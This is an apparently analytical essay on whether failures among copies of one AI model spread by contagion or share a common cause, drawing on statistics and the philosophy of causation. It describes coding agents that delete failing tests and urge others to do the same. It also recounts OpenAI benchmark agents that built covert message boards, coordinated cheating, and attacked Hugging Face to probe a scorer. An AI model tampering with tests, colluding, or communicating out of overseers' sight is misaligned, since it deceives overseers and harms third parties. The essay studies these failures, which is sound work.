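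The distinction matters to an employer. If some people are accident-prone, turning away applicants with many past accidents should make the workplace safer. If accidents instead raise a worker's later risk, for instance by damaging their confidence, preventing a first accident also prevents some later ones. Bates and Neyman's *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness* (1952) describes attempts to select workers by their accident records. Its second part is about telling proneness apart from a version of Pólya's model in which risk depends on previous accidents and experience.

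The timing of events sometimes helps distinguish contagion from a common cause. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled counts of illness, describe two contagious processes that lead to the negative binomial distribution. In one, every illness adds a fixed amount to the risk of another, so illnesses tend to come faster over time. A constant hidden rate of illness would not produce this pattern. In the other, called a Pólya process, the risk also falls as time passes without an illness. The two effects balance, so the timing looks exactly as it would with a constant hidden rate.

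Even if deletions speed up, that does not prove contagion among the coding agents. More of them may reach the broken test as the day goes on, which could speed up deletions without any agent reading a note.

De Finetti's theorem shows how general the problem is. It applies to *exchangeable* sequences, in which the probability of a pattern of failures depends only on how many agents fail. If such a sequence could continue indefinitely, its probabilities match those of a mixture model with some distribution of hidden rates. Any contagious process that meets these conditions therefore has a common-cause counterpart that fits the failures equally well.

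A shared hidden failure rate cannot explain some patterns of failure. Suppose two agents share a single copy of a test, and whichever reaches it first always deletes it. Exactly one agent then deletes the test, and each is equally likely to do so. No hidden rate can reproduce this, because two agents that fail independently at the same rate will sometimes both fail or both succeed, whatever the rate. The firm could conclude that one agent's action had affected the other's, although here the first deletion prevented a second rather than causing one.

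Contagion along particular links also breaks exchangeability. If each agent writes only to the next one in a chain, neighbours will fail together more often than agents at opposite ends. A single hidden rate cannot explain this, but a more complicated common cause can. The chain might follow the order of the project's files, so that neighbours work on similar code and encounter similar tests, just as agents on the payment system share both a folder and a broken test.

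### What can vary when the weights are fixed

In Greenwood and Yule's model, the hidden rate varied between workers, who differ in many ways. For copies of a model, it would vary between fleets, or between days for the same fleet. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 agents on the same model every day, and the daily number of deletions ranges from 50 to 600. The weights are the same each day, so they can't explain why the hidden rate varies.

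If a common cause explains the variation, it must therefore lie in the environment. On some days, the firm may have broken a test, changed the agents' instructions, or assigned harder features. If the agents' contexts were equivalent every day and the agents did not influence each other, the daily totals would stay much closer to their average.

Contagion could make the number of deletions vary much more from day to day, even if each day began the same way. One day an agent might delete a test early and many others read its note, while on another day no agent deletes a test until the evening. Because the weights are fixed, the firm has reason to look for a channel between agents or a change in what the agents encountered, but it cannot tell from this alone whether contagion or the environment was the cause.

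The weights could still be the hidden cause if the fleets being compared ran different models, or if a vendor replaced the model halfway through the week. The firm should therefore check that the weights were the same before it blames the environment.

### One copy's failure as evidence about the others

A hidden rate can also be constant but unknown. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has broken a test. If someone has, each agent deletes the test with probability 0.3, and if not, with probability 0.001. Before the firm checks any agent, the chance that a given agent will delete the test is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 3%.

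Then one agent deletes the test. The chance that the test is broken rises to 0.03 / 0.0309, or about 97%, and the chance that the next agent deletes it rises to about 29%. The agents have no shared folder, so the first deletion did not affect the next agent. It only gave the firm evidence that the test is broken, which affects both agents.

The firm can see the difference by intervening, because stopping the agent that deleted the test leaves the next agent's chance of failure at 29%, while repairing the test lowers it to 0.1%.

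If one agent deletes the test at five in the afternoon, that is evidence that other agents deleted it at nine in the morning, even though the later deletion cannot have caused the earlier ones. The same is true in Pólya's urn, where each draw affects only later draws. If the second ball is red, the first was red with probability 2/3, the same as the probability that the second is red if the first was. A correlation between two agents' failures therefore does not show whether either influenced the other, or which one did.

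How much a firm can learn from one failure depends on what it already knows. If it has watched 10,000 copies in the same situation and 3,000 have failed, one more failure barely changes its estimate of how likely the next copy is to fail. With a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task, the first failure can change that estimate a great deal. It is stronger evidence about another copy than one employee's misconduct is about a colleague, because the copies have the same weights. But the contexts must also be alike, so cheating under one set of instructions may be weak evidence about copies whose instructions contain the sentence that stopped all cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

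A firm may therefore be right to pause all 1,000 agents after a single deletion, even if they cannot communicate, but any further deletions it then finds would not prove that the behaviour spread.

### Records and interventions

The firm needs more than the list of failures, and the most useful addition would be a record of what each agent read and when. Missions without contact are so informative because no agent's output could have reached another, which rules out contagion. If an agent deleted the test before it opened the note, the note did not cause that deletion.

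Such a record has to cover more than messages, because agents can also influence each other through code, test results or file names that nobody intended as communication. When an agent reads a note and then deletes a test, contagion is possible but not certain, because the agent might have deleted the test without reading the note.

Comparing agents that read the note with agents that didn't helps show whether it caused the deletions. Suppose 150 of the 500 agents that read the note deleted the test, compared with 25 of the 500 that never saw it. The note is then a plausible cause of many of the deletions, provided both groups had similar tasks and encountered the same tests. If instead 150 agents in each group deleted the test, the note probably made little difference on average.

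An experimenter can tell the two models apart by intervening, without having to find two groups that happen to be alike. If the first failure occurs naturally, the next agent fails with probability 2/3 in both models, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. In Pólya's urn, causing the first failure means putting in an extra red ball instead of waiting for a red draw, and the next draw is then also red with probability 2/3. In the mixture model, a failure the experimenter causes gives no information about the hidden rate, so the next agent's probability of failing remains 1/2.

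The firm could test whether notes recommending deletion can cause the coding agents to delete things by putting such a note in randomly chosen folders and comparing deletions between folders with and without it. To find out whether the agents' own notes cause deletions in ordinary work, the firm could instead remove those notes from randomly chosen folders. Neither experiment settles what it would mean to change one copy's decision while leaving the other copies, which have the same weights, unchanged.

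In something close to an intervention, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a smaller set of 1,901 handoff missions with the much stronger model Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. Grok failed 33 missions, and Mistral Small failed the same 33. These joint failures could have happened because Mistral Small followed Grok's mistakes, or because missions that were too hard for Grok were also too hard for Mistral Small.

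Mistral Small failed 5.9% of missions after receiving Grok's work, compared with 37.2% after receiving work from a copy of itself. The missions came from the same generators, so the difference suggests that the first agent's output strongly affects the second agent's chance of failing. Yet Mistral Small failed 39.4% of missions when it went first, with no other agent's work to rely on. If the two positions are about equally difficult, receiving a copy's work left its chance of failure almost unchanged, and many of the second agents that repeated a copy's mistake would have failed without seeing it.

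## Whether the question has an answer for copies of one model

More runs of the handoff missions could show how many of those repeated mistakes the agents would have made anyway, but no amount of data would resolve some doubts about whether "contagion or common cause?" has an answer for copies of one model. Three arguments that it has no answer fail: that the weights are always the common cause, that a copy which fails after reading a message was going to fail regardless, and that copies run a single computation and so cannot cause each other's acts. These arguments do show that the question is incomplete until someone specifies which copy it is about, what the alternative was, and by what time.

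### Are the weights always the common cause?

Suppose 300 agents with the same weights have each deleted a test. None of them would have done so if their weights had made them resist every such temptation. If several events have a common cause whenever they all depend on the same factor, then the weights are the common cause of all 300 deletions, whether or not the agents read each other's notes.

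That definition of a common cause is too broad, because it includes standing conditions such as the shared weights. Oxygen is a standing condition for house fires, and if it counted as the common cause of every fire in a street, no fire could count as having spread from another house.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives a more exact account of how a cause relates to the conditions around it. In its example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. But the short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, and the others would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie calls such a factor an *inus condition*: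 an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

For the coding agents, let W stand for susceptible weights, T for the broken test and N for the note. Because of sampling, nothing guarantees a deletion, so "sufficient" here means enough to bring an agent's context into S(W). Leaving out the other conditions, an agent is in danger if (W and T) or (W and N), which is the same as W and (T or N). This formula expresses the thesis of a common susceptibility, since the weights belong to both combinations, as Mackie's definition allows. For the same reason, knowing that an agent has these weights doesn't tell us which route its failure took.

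Mackie adds that people look for causes within a *causal field*, a range of cases in which the effect sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't. If we ask why a man has developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the radiation cannot be the answer, because it is present throughout the field. Likewise, the weights can be the cause among agents on five different models that all meet the same broken test, as in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but not among the copies in one fleet, which all have the same weights.

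Mackie admits that it is generally arbitrary whether a feature counts as part of the field or as a possible cause, but it cannot be both at once. Someone who asks what made some of these copies fail, and answers with the weights that all of them share, is treating the weights as both.

Lawyers make a similar distinction. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that a court looking for the cause of a fire will name a short circuit or a dropped cigarette but not the oxygen. According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. They drew it mainly by looking for abnormal events and human choices, and Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* finds support for both criteria in experimental psychology.

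Some of these experiments bear directly on the weights. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, cites one by Cheng and Novick in which people did not regard a factor as a cause if it was always present. Other researchers found that people tend to name the less common of two factors as the cause when the outcome requires both, and the more common one when both are present but either would have been enough.

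Most people would therefore blame the note, not the weights. But if an agent had encountered both a note and a broken test, and either alone would have been enough, which one people blamed could depend on which is more common in general. That has nothing to do with what happened to this agent, so the firm should not rely on people's intuitions about "the" cause.

A sceptic could go further and say the whole distinction is about people's interests. John Stuart Mill called the way we pick out causes "capricious", and David Lewis dismissed it as "invidious discrimination". Hart and Honoré themselves described a famine that an Indian peasant blames on drought and the World Food Authority blames on the government's failure to store food. In the same way, the firm may blame the note while the company that trained the model blames the weights. Woodward replies that these choices follow regular patterns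 and often have a purpose, such as identifying the best factor to change. The firm might blame the note, for example, because it can close a folder but cannot retrain the model.

The answer need not depend on anyone's purposes once the question is specific enough. Schaffer argues in *Causal Contextualism* that a causal claim has four parts: *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**. For example, a railway switch can send a train down a broken track to disaster, a slow local track, or a fast express track. Someone sets it to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused them to arrive. Setting it to local rather than express caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, but it didn't cause them to arrive, because they would have arrived either way. A rough test is whether *e\** would have happened if *c\** had.

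On this account, having these weights rather than a more resistant model's may well have caused agent B to delete the test rather than keep it. But if agent C, another copy, kept the test, the weights can't explain why B deleted it and C didn't, because both agents have the same weights.

Biologists have debated the same issue about genes. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) asks why biologists single out genes when the rest of the cell is just as necessary for an organism's traits. Waters answers with experiments on the eye colour of fruit flies. Many factors could have changed the colour, but only one gene actually varied in the flies the experimenters bred. That gene was therefore the "actual difference maker" in this population, regardless of the experimenters' interests. The weights don't vary between copies of one model, so in a fleet of such copies they are only a potential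 difference maker.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that choosing a population also determines which causes are eligible, so interests are still involved. This seems right, because a firm that looks only at its own fleet excludes the weights as a possible cause, while a regulator that compares fleets running different models does not. But Northcott and Waters agree that once the population and the effect are fixed, the facts determine which factors made the difference. The firm and the regulator can therefore give different answers without contradicting each other.

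### Would the copy have failed anyway?

The next argument is that a note can lead an agent to delete a test only if the agent's weights and context already dispose it to do so. The note then just triggers the deletion, and the real cause is the disposition, which every copy has.

This confuses two dispositions. The agents in the original example have a 0.3 chance of deleting a test after reading the note, but only a 0.001 chance when a test is merely hard. Similarly, dry wood is disposed to burn only in the sense that it burns if something lights it. Whether an agent would have deleted the test without the note is a separate question, and the answer varies from case to case. In each of the following four cases, agent A deletes a test and writes a note recommending the same, and agent B, another copy of the model, reads the note and deletes the test too.

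Suppose the two agents have identical contexts until agent B reads the note, and the software always picks the most likely token, so nothing is left to chance. Agent A runs an hour ahead and deletes the test at two o'clock, so agent B would delete it at three even without the note. Agent B reads the note shortly before three and deletes the test at three. Agent B would have worked out everything in the note by itself, and the note changed neither whether nor when it deleted the test. In this case, the argument that agent B would have failed anyway is correct.

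Even so, the note may have caused the deletion in another sense. In a standard example that Woodward discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Everyone still agrees that Suzy's rock broke the bottle. In experiments with simulated collisions, people gave the object that hit first the highest possible rating as a cause and the other object a rating of zero, regardless of how often each one usually hit first.

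One way to tell the real cause from the backup is to look for a process that was cut short. Mackie discusses an example by Michael Scriven in which a man's condition at 4:00 guarantees a stroke at 4:55 and death at 5:00. But a heart attack at 4:50 kills him at 5:00. The heart attack is the cause because it prevented the stroke. Likewise, if agent B was still trying to pass the test and stopped when it read the note, the note cut short B's own progress toward the deletion.

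Once agent B reads the note, the two agents also no longer match perfectly, because agent B has something in its context that agent A never had. The note could even have made agent B suspicious and prevented the deletion. So the fact that agent B would have failed without the note did not guarantee that it would fail after reading it.

In the second case, the original story of the note, the agents start with identical contexts and the software samples at random. Agent A was no more inclined than the others to delete the hard test, and did so only because of an unlikely draw. Its note then passes the result of that draw on to 999 copies. About 300 of them follow the note, and almost none of those would have failed without it, even though they were indistinguishable from agent A at the start.

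This case is the clearest evidence that identical copies can infect each other. A model's weights and context fix only the probabilities of what it will do, so agent B can't be sure what agent A did, even though they share the same context. The note contains no new facts about the project, but agent B learns from it what agent A did, and that can change agent B's behaviour.

The third case needs no randomness, because the agents' contexts differ. Agent A has opened a log showing that nobody has checked the tests for months. Agent B has not seen the log and could not have worked out its contents, because the weights were fixed before anyone wrote it. The note therefore gives agent B new information, as a message between two people might. As the thesis describes, the fact that persuaded agent A to delete the test also persuades agent B because they share weights. Without the note, agent B would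 have kept the test unless it had come across the log itself.

In the fourth case, agent B would have found the log an hour later without the note, so the note only brings the failure forward. Agent B deletes the test at three o'clock instead of four. The note caused agent B to have deleted the test by half past three, but not to have deleted it by evening. Schaffer makes a similar point about the death of Socrates. Drinking hemlock instead of wine determined whether Socrates died within the period in question. If the alternative is that he would have died in old age, it determined when he died.

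A difference of an hour can matter. If the firm restricts access to the tests at half past three, an agent that would have deleted one at four no longer can. An earlier deletion also gives agent B an extra hour to write notes of its own. So even if one agent would have failed by evening anyway, saying so may be misleading about the fleet.

### Do copies run a single computation?

The most radical argument comes from decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a player and a perfect psychological twin in separate rooms, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

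The players cannot affect each other's choices, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, therefore recommends defecting. But the twins reason in the same way, so they will make the same choice. If both defect, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1 million each would get if both cooperated.

Lewis argued in 1979 that this prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a visible $1,000. The twin's choice corresponds to the prediction. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed the equivalence, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends it. In both problems, however, two events match although neither causes the other.

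Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too. They say both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. This dependence need not involve a common cause in the ordinary sense, since two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one made by humans and one by aliens, would agree even with no relevant shared history.

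One could use this idea to argue that contagion makes no sense for copies. To find out whether agent A's deletion caused agent B's, we have to ask what agent B would have done if agent A had kept the test. But two copies with the same input compute the same function. If that function had returned "keep" for agent A, it would also have returned "keep" for agent B, with or without a note. We then couldn't separate the effect of the note from the effect of the shared computation.

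But an agent can depend on both a shared function and a message. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, and give the example of a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. An agent that reads another copy's note is like a second calculator because it runs the same function as the other copy, and like the scribe because it reads the other copy's output. If someone covers the first calculator's display, the second calculator still shows the same answer, but the scribe has nothing to write. An agent that would have kept the test if it hadn't read the note depends on the note as the scribe depends on the display.

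The argument also requires supposing that the model's output for a given context had been different. If the software never samples, that output is a mathematical fact, and supposing it had been different is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that there are no good models for supposing impossible propositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so supposing that a function returned a different output would imply every possible outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical.

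The firm can suppose a change in one copy's act that leaves the other copies as they were, and such a change is possible. If the software samples, agent A could have drawn a different token. If it does not, a power cut could have stopped agent A before it deleted the test, or the note could have failed to reach the folder. In each case, the function stays the same, and it makes sense to ask what agent B would then have done.

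Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction between types and tokens (a token here is a single occurrence, not a piece of text). A follower of causal decision theory considers changing one particular act, the token, while a follower of functional decision theory considers changing the output of the decision function wherever it is computed, the type. Contagion concerns particular acts and messages, whereas changing the type would be more like retraining the model, which changes what every copy does in the same situation. Schwarz asks why functional decision theory does not simply suppose that the agent is of a kind that chooses differently. For copies of a model, this means supposing that the firm had used other weights, which is possible.

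The agents also share less computation than the argument requires. The twins have the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, but the agents' contexts usually differ, so the same weights can produce different outputs. Even with identical contexts, if agent A samples an unlikely output, as in the second case, agent B is no more likely to sample it too.

Another objection to functional decision theory is that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means "negative" on both, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" on the foreign one. Copies of a model largely avoid this problem because the same software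 interprets all their outputs.

But MacAskill also finds no sharp line between a prediction that represents someone's reasoning and a mere statistical regularity, and copies of one model raise a similar problem. Two agents' contexts may differ at first by a single word, then by a file, and eventually by a whole day's work. Early on, it is natural to say that they are carrying out the same computation. Later, they only tend to respond in similar ways, and the change happens at no particular moment. The argument applies fully only while the contexts are identical, which may not be long for working agents.

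Copies of one model can be connected even when none of them causes another to act. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in another half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, the double is certain to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", which is not true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. When the software does not sample, one copy's deletion of the test likewise guarantees that every copy in exactly the same context will delete it. But if a firm called this contagion too, it would not know which failures it could stop by closing the folder.

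### The fleet as one agent

Someone could accept all this and still say that "contagion" is the wrong word because the fleet is one agent in many places. On this view, the shared folder is the agent's memory, and when agent B reads agent A's note, the fleet is remembering something. We wouldn't say that a person who acts on a memory has caught something from their earlier self.

The view is more plausible for copies of a model than for people. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied pairs of agents that kept only their files when they lost their context. An agent that then opens its own file is in much the same position as a copy that opens it for the first time. Both have the same weights and read the same text, and neither has any other record of having written it. So for these systems, the difference between remembering and being told depends partly on which process the software counts as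 the same instance.

Other evidence fits the view badly. The three rival instances in Anthropic's experiment sabotaged each other, and the warned agents in *Mind Viruses* often argued affected ones out of an idea. One could still call the instances in each case a single agent, but its parts would have different instructions, know different things and sometimes work against each other. The firm needs to know about those differences to predict which instances will fail.

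The number of agents does not affect the causal question. If a person writes "bridge closed" in a diary and takes another route the next day, the entry caused the detour, although only one person was involved. Mackie's later account, as set out in *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, requires a cause and its effect to be distinct events. It doesn't require distinct agents, and two deletions an hour apart on different machines are distinct events. If the fleet is one agent, the firm can still ask whether that agent would have deleted 299 more tests without the memory of the first deletion, and the answer is the same as before.

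The view that the fleet is one agent may matter more for responsibility. If it is right, it makes little sense to blame the instance that wrote the note more than those that followed it. But the firm would still have the same reasons to close the folder.

### The question in a form that has an answer

The firm can ask whether agent B would have deleted the test by a given time if no other agent's output had reached it. If it would not have, contagion contributed to the deletion. The firm can ask the same about an outside trigger, such as the broken test. If removing either one alone would have led agent B to keep the test, both contributed.

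The answer can depend on the comparison, even when the events are the same. Suppose agent B finds the broken test in the morning and keeps it. At three o'clock it reads agent A's note and immediately deletes the test, which it would have deleted at four without the note. Agent C reads the same note but has no broken tests, and it deletes nothing. A fleet running another model, with the same broken test and the same notes, also deletes nothing.

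| Comparison | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| Agent B at 3:30, with and without the note | The note |
| Agent B by evening, with and without the note | Nothing, since it would have deleted the test at four |
| Agent B and agent C, which both read the note | The broken test |
| This fleet and the fleet on the other model | The weights |

Every row is correct, so people who disagree about whether such a case was "really" contagion may have different rows in mind. The question about agent B can also have different answers for two histories with the same pattern of failures, such as Pólya's urn and a hidden failure rate.

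The firm also has to say which outputs it imagines removing. Copies often write similar notes, so if agent A's note had gone missing, agent B might have read much the same advice from agent D. Mackie describes a crime by Smith and Jones, whose criminal organisation would have sent others if they had not acted. Their actions caused the crime, although it would have happened without them. Similarly, agent B may have needed a note from another agent, but not necessarily agent A's. To find out whether contagion was involved at all, the firm should imagine that no notes from other agents had arrived. To find out whether agent A's note made a difference, it should imagine removing only that note.

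What replaces the note also matters. If agent B deletes a test with probability 0.3 after reading the note, 0.001 with no note, and 0.05 after a note that only complains about the test, then the recommendation accounts for only part of the note's effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains that some philosophers specify an alternative only for the cause or only for the effect. For copies, specifying both is safer, because the answer depends on what agent B would have read instead and on whether keeping the test until half past three counts as keeping it.

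Chance is one reason the answer can remain indeterminate even when the question is fully specified. Suppose an agent deletes the broken test with probability 0.5 if it has read a note and 0.3 if it has not, and agent B has read a note and deleted the test. These probabilities don't settle whether B would have deleted the test without the note. On average, of 100 agents that read a note, 50 delete the test and 30 would have deleted it without the note. If those 30 are all among the 50 that deleted it, the note was necessary for 20 of the 50 deletions, or 40%. If the 30 are all among the agents that kept the test, the note was necessary for all 50 deletions and prevented 30 others. If the outcomes with and without the note are independent, it was necessary for 35 of the 50 deletions, or 70%.

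The probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 are compatible with all of these. The firm could try to choose between them by supposing that the random numbers would have been the same without the note. But the note changes the probabilities from the first token onwards, so the same random numbers would soon be used to select words in a different text. It isn't clear that there is any fact about what agent B's draws would have been. The firm may therefore know exactly how much the note raised agent B's chance of failing and still have no definite answer about whether agent B would have failed without it. Turning such probabilities into shares of the whole outcome is a further problem.

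Another source is two sufficient causes that act at the same moment. In Mackie's example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette in the same place, and the barn catches fire. If either would have been enough, the barn would have burned without the other. Mackie thought our ordinary concept of a cause does not deal clearly with such cases, so we are free to adopt a rule for them.

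An agent can be in this position whenever a note and a failing test are both in its context. An observer can see which of two rocks reaches the bottle first, but a language model uses everything in its context together when it computes the next token, so neither input need come first. If either would have led agent B to delete the test, the firm can establish that B would still have deleted it if only the note had been absent, or if only the test had not been failing, but not if both had been so. There may be nothing more to find out about which one B acted on.

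The boundaries of an instance can also be unclear. Suppose an agent decides to delete a test, but before it acts, the software copies its context ten times and starts a new instance from each copy. All ten delete the test. This could be a single decision carried out ten times, or contagion from one instance to ten others. Either way, none of the ten would have deleted the test without the context it inherited. But the original agent's transmission number is zero under the first description and ten under the second, so anyone counting transmissions has to decide beforehand what counts as a new instance.

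## Describing mixed causes, with the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents as the case

Asking what agent B would have done without a note explains only one agent's behavior at a time. In the largest real incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and both shared triggers and contagion contributed at several stages. Causal graphs like the one Shalizi and Thomas used for friendship can help describe such a mixture.

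### Six causal graphs

The table describes six simple graphs in terms of the coding agents. The shared weights are a standing condition in all six, and they change only in the last.

| Graph | What happens | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trigger | A broken test leads A, B and C each to delete it | Repairing the test |
| Chain | A deletes a test and writes to B, which deletes one and writes to C | Blocking any message, which protects every agent further along |
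| Primed message | B meets the broken test and keeps it, then reads A's note and deletes it | Repairing the test early or blocking the note |
| Merger | A and D start deleting tests separately, then find each other and work together | Blocking contact prevents the joint work, but not either start |
| Broadcast | A writes one note, and B, C and D all read it | Removing the note before the others read it |
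| Training route | Copies delete tests during training and earn rewards for it, so later copies are more inclined to do the same | Changing the training or the weights |

In the primed message case, both explanations apply to a single agent. For example, an agent might delete a test with probability 0.05 if it sees only the broken test, 0.05 if it sees only the note, and 0.4 if it sees both. The broken test then matters mainly because it makes the agent more susceptible to the note.

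A broadcast, like the note in the original story, is contagion by origin. But B, C and D read it separately and do not affect each other, so for them it works like a common cause. A firm that looked only at the readers would see them fail at about the same time without exchanging messages, and might search for a broken test. Blocking messages among the readers would not help either.

The training route requires reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Contagion may occur during training if one copy's message helps another copy earn a reward. Later copies never read that message, but they start with weights that the earlier copies' behaviour helped to shape. From then on, the disposition to behave that way is a standing condition like any other.

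### When a common cause explains a correlation

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events, A and B, occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, C. That cause must *screen off* the events from each other, meaning that once we know whether C was present, learning that one event occurred no longer changes the probability of the other. In symbols, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and the same holds when C is absent.

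The firm can use this to notice a mixture of causes. Suppose every agent meets the broken test, and A deletes it with probability 0.3. B also deletes it with probability 0.3 if A keeps it, but if A deletes it, A's note raises B's probability to 0.5. Both agents then delete the test 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time. B deletes it 36% of the time overall, so if the broken test screened the two agents off from each other, both would delete it only 0.3 × 0.36 = 10.8% of the time. The broken test therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The remaining correlation could come from contagion or from another shared trigger that nobody has recorded.

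Screening off does not show the direction of causation. If A can affect B only through a note, then once the firm knows whether B read the note, A's deletion gives it no further information about B. The note meets Reichenbach's condition even though it is a link in a causal chain from A to B. To tell such a chain from a shared trigger, the firm has to find out who wrote the note and when.

### Root causes, coupling factors and cascades

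Reliability engineers distinguish the *root cause* of a failure from its *coupling factor*. The root cause is the basic reason a component failed, which engineers would have to correct to prevent a repeat. The coupling factor exposes several components to that cause, and it can be a shared procedure or a shared design. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, two valves that should have let emergency cooling water through were closed, probably because workers had shut them for a test two days earlier and not reopened them. The failure to reopen them was the root cause, and the test procedure that covered both valves was the coupling factor.

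In a *cascading failure*, one component's failure makes another fail. In August 2003, a power line in Ohio sagged into a tree and shut down. Its current moved to other lines, which heated up, sagged and touched trees too. Eventually, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The utility had let trees grow too tall under several of its lines.

Engineers usually count cascades separately from common-cause failures, but the trees would have contributed to both, because they left each line vulnerable to extra current from a neighbouring line and to a hot day. Shared weights likewise make the coding agents vulnerable to both kinds of failure, and they count as a coupling factor when a broken test is the root cause.

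### Impossible tasks as a shared trigger

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a given piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all got software packages from the same internal store. Some agents found they could leave messages for each other there.

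Most of the messages concerned ways to cheat on the benchmark. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. According to METR, whose staff investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the main message board took part. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

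The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. No one intended this, and the agents had no approved way to pass such a task. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

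That is strong evidence of a shared trigger, though the figure may overstate the effect of impossibility itself. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. An agent with an impossible task probably works longer, which gives it more time to come across the board. In the engineers' terms, the faulty tasks are a root cause and the shared weights are a coupling factor. A cascade could spread among the agents through the package store.

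### Boards and mailboxes with several origins

An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main board on July 8 with a request for help. It did not know that other agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, so the two boards had separate origins, as in the merger graph. The main board became much more popular than the other, with 53 agents posting on it within three hours.

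Most of the arriving agents were responding to a board that the founder had created, but the founder thought they had discovered messaging at the same time as it had, according to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning. It was partly right, because the agents on the earlier board had discovered messaging without it. An agent's sincere account of an incident can therefore still get the causes wrong.

The history of the mailboxes is easier to follow. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble finding messages on the crowded board and set up its own mailbox. In its reasoning, it described this as a possible new convention, and METR believes that it had not copied the first agent. Several hours after that, another agent inspected an existing mailbox, reasoned that it would use the same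 convention, and set one up. Mailboxes thus had two separate origins before they spread from agent to agent. Researchers could learn this from the agents' reasoning but not from a count of mailboxes.

Some agents formed teams with others that had exactly the same task. The task was then both a shared trigger and the reason the agents were connected. This is the same confounding through context that could mislead the firm about its payment agents. The agents also influenced one another through these connections. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder introduced itself and said it had a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received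 an assignment that could be traced back to it, often through a branching chain of other agents.

### New boards after a wipe

Agents had been exchanging messages on an earlier board in the same store since May, and their activity caused the store to fail on July 4. Two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which it says erased every message on the old board. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were exchanging messages again.

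A chain that depended on the old messages cannot explain the new boards. But the impossible tasks and the shared store were still there, and might have led new agents to the same idea. Training is another possible cause. OpenAI reviewed records of its models' reasoning and found that some had learned to use improvised channels during training. In some cases, an agent wrote a note in shared infrastructure to aid its own memory or test the system. Another agent found the note and inferred that it could work with others there. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

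OpenAI believes the habit developed from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful. It also reports that the July agents on the research model had been trained while a message board was available, and concludes that this probably made the idea of a board more obvious to them.

The evidence for the training route is good but incomplete. In a training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication remained about as common, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more frequent. Training may therefore have changed what agents did with a channel more than how often they looked for one. To measure training's effect, OpenAI would have to give the July tasks to versions of the model saved before and after the boards appeared in training, starting each run with an empty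 store.

The training route and the shared trigger could both have contributed. Training could have made the model more inclined to look for other agents, and impossible tasks could then have triggered that inclination. In that case, the May agents would have influenced the July agents even though none of their messages survived.

### How the attack spread

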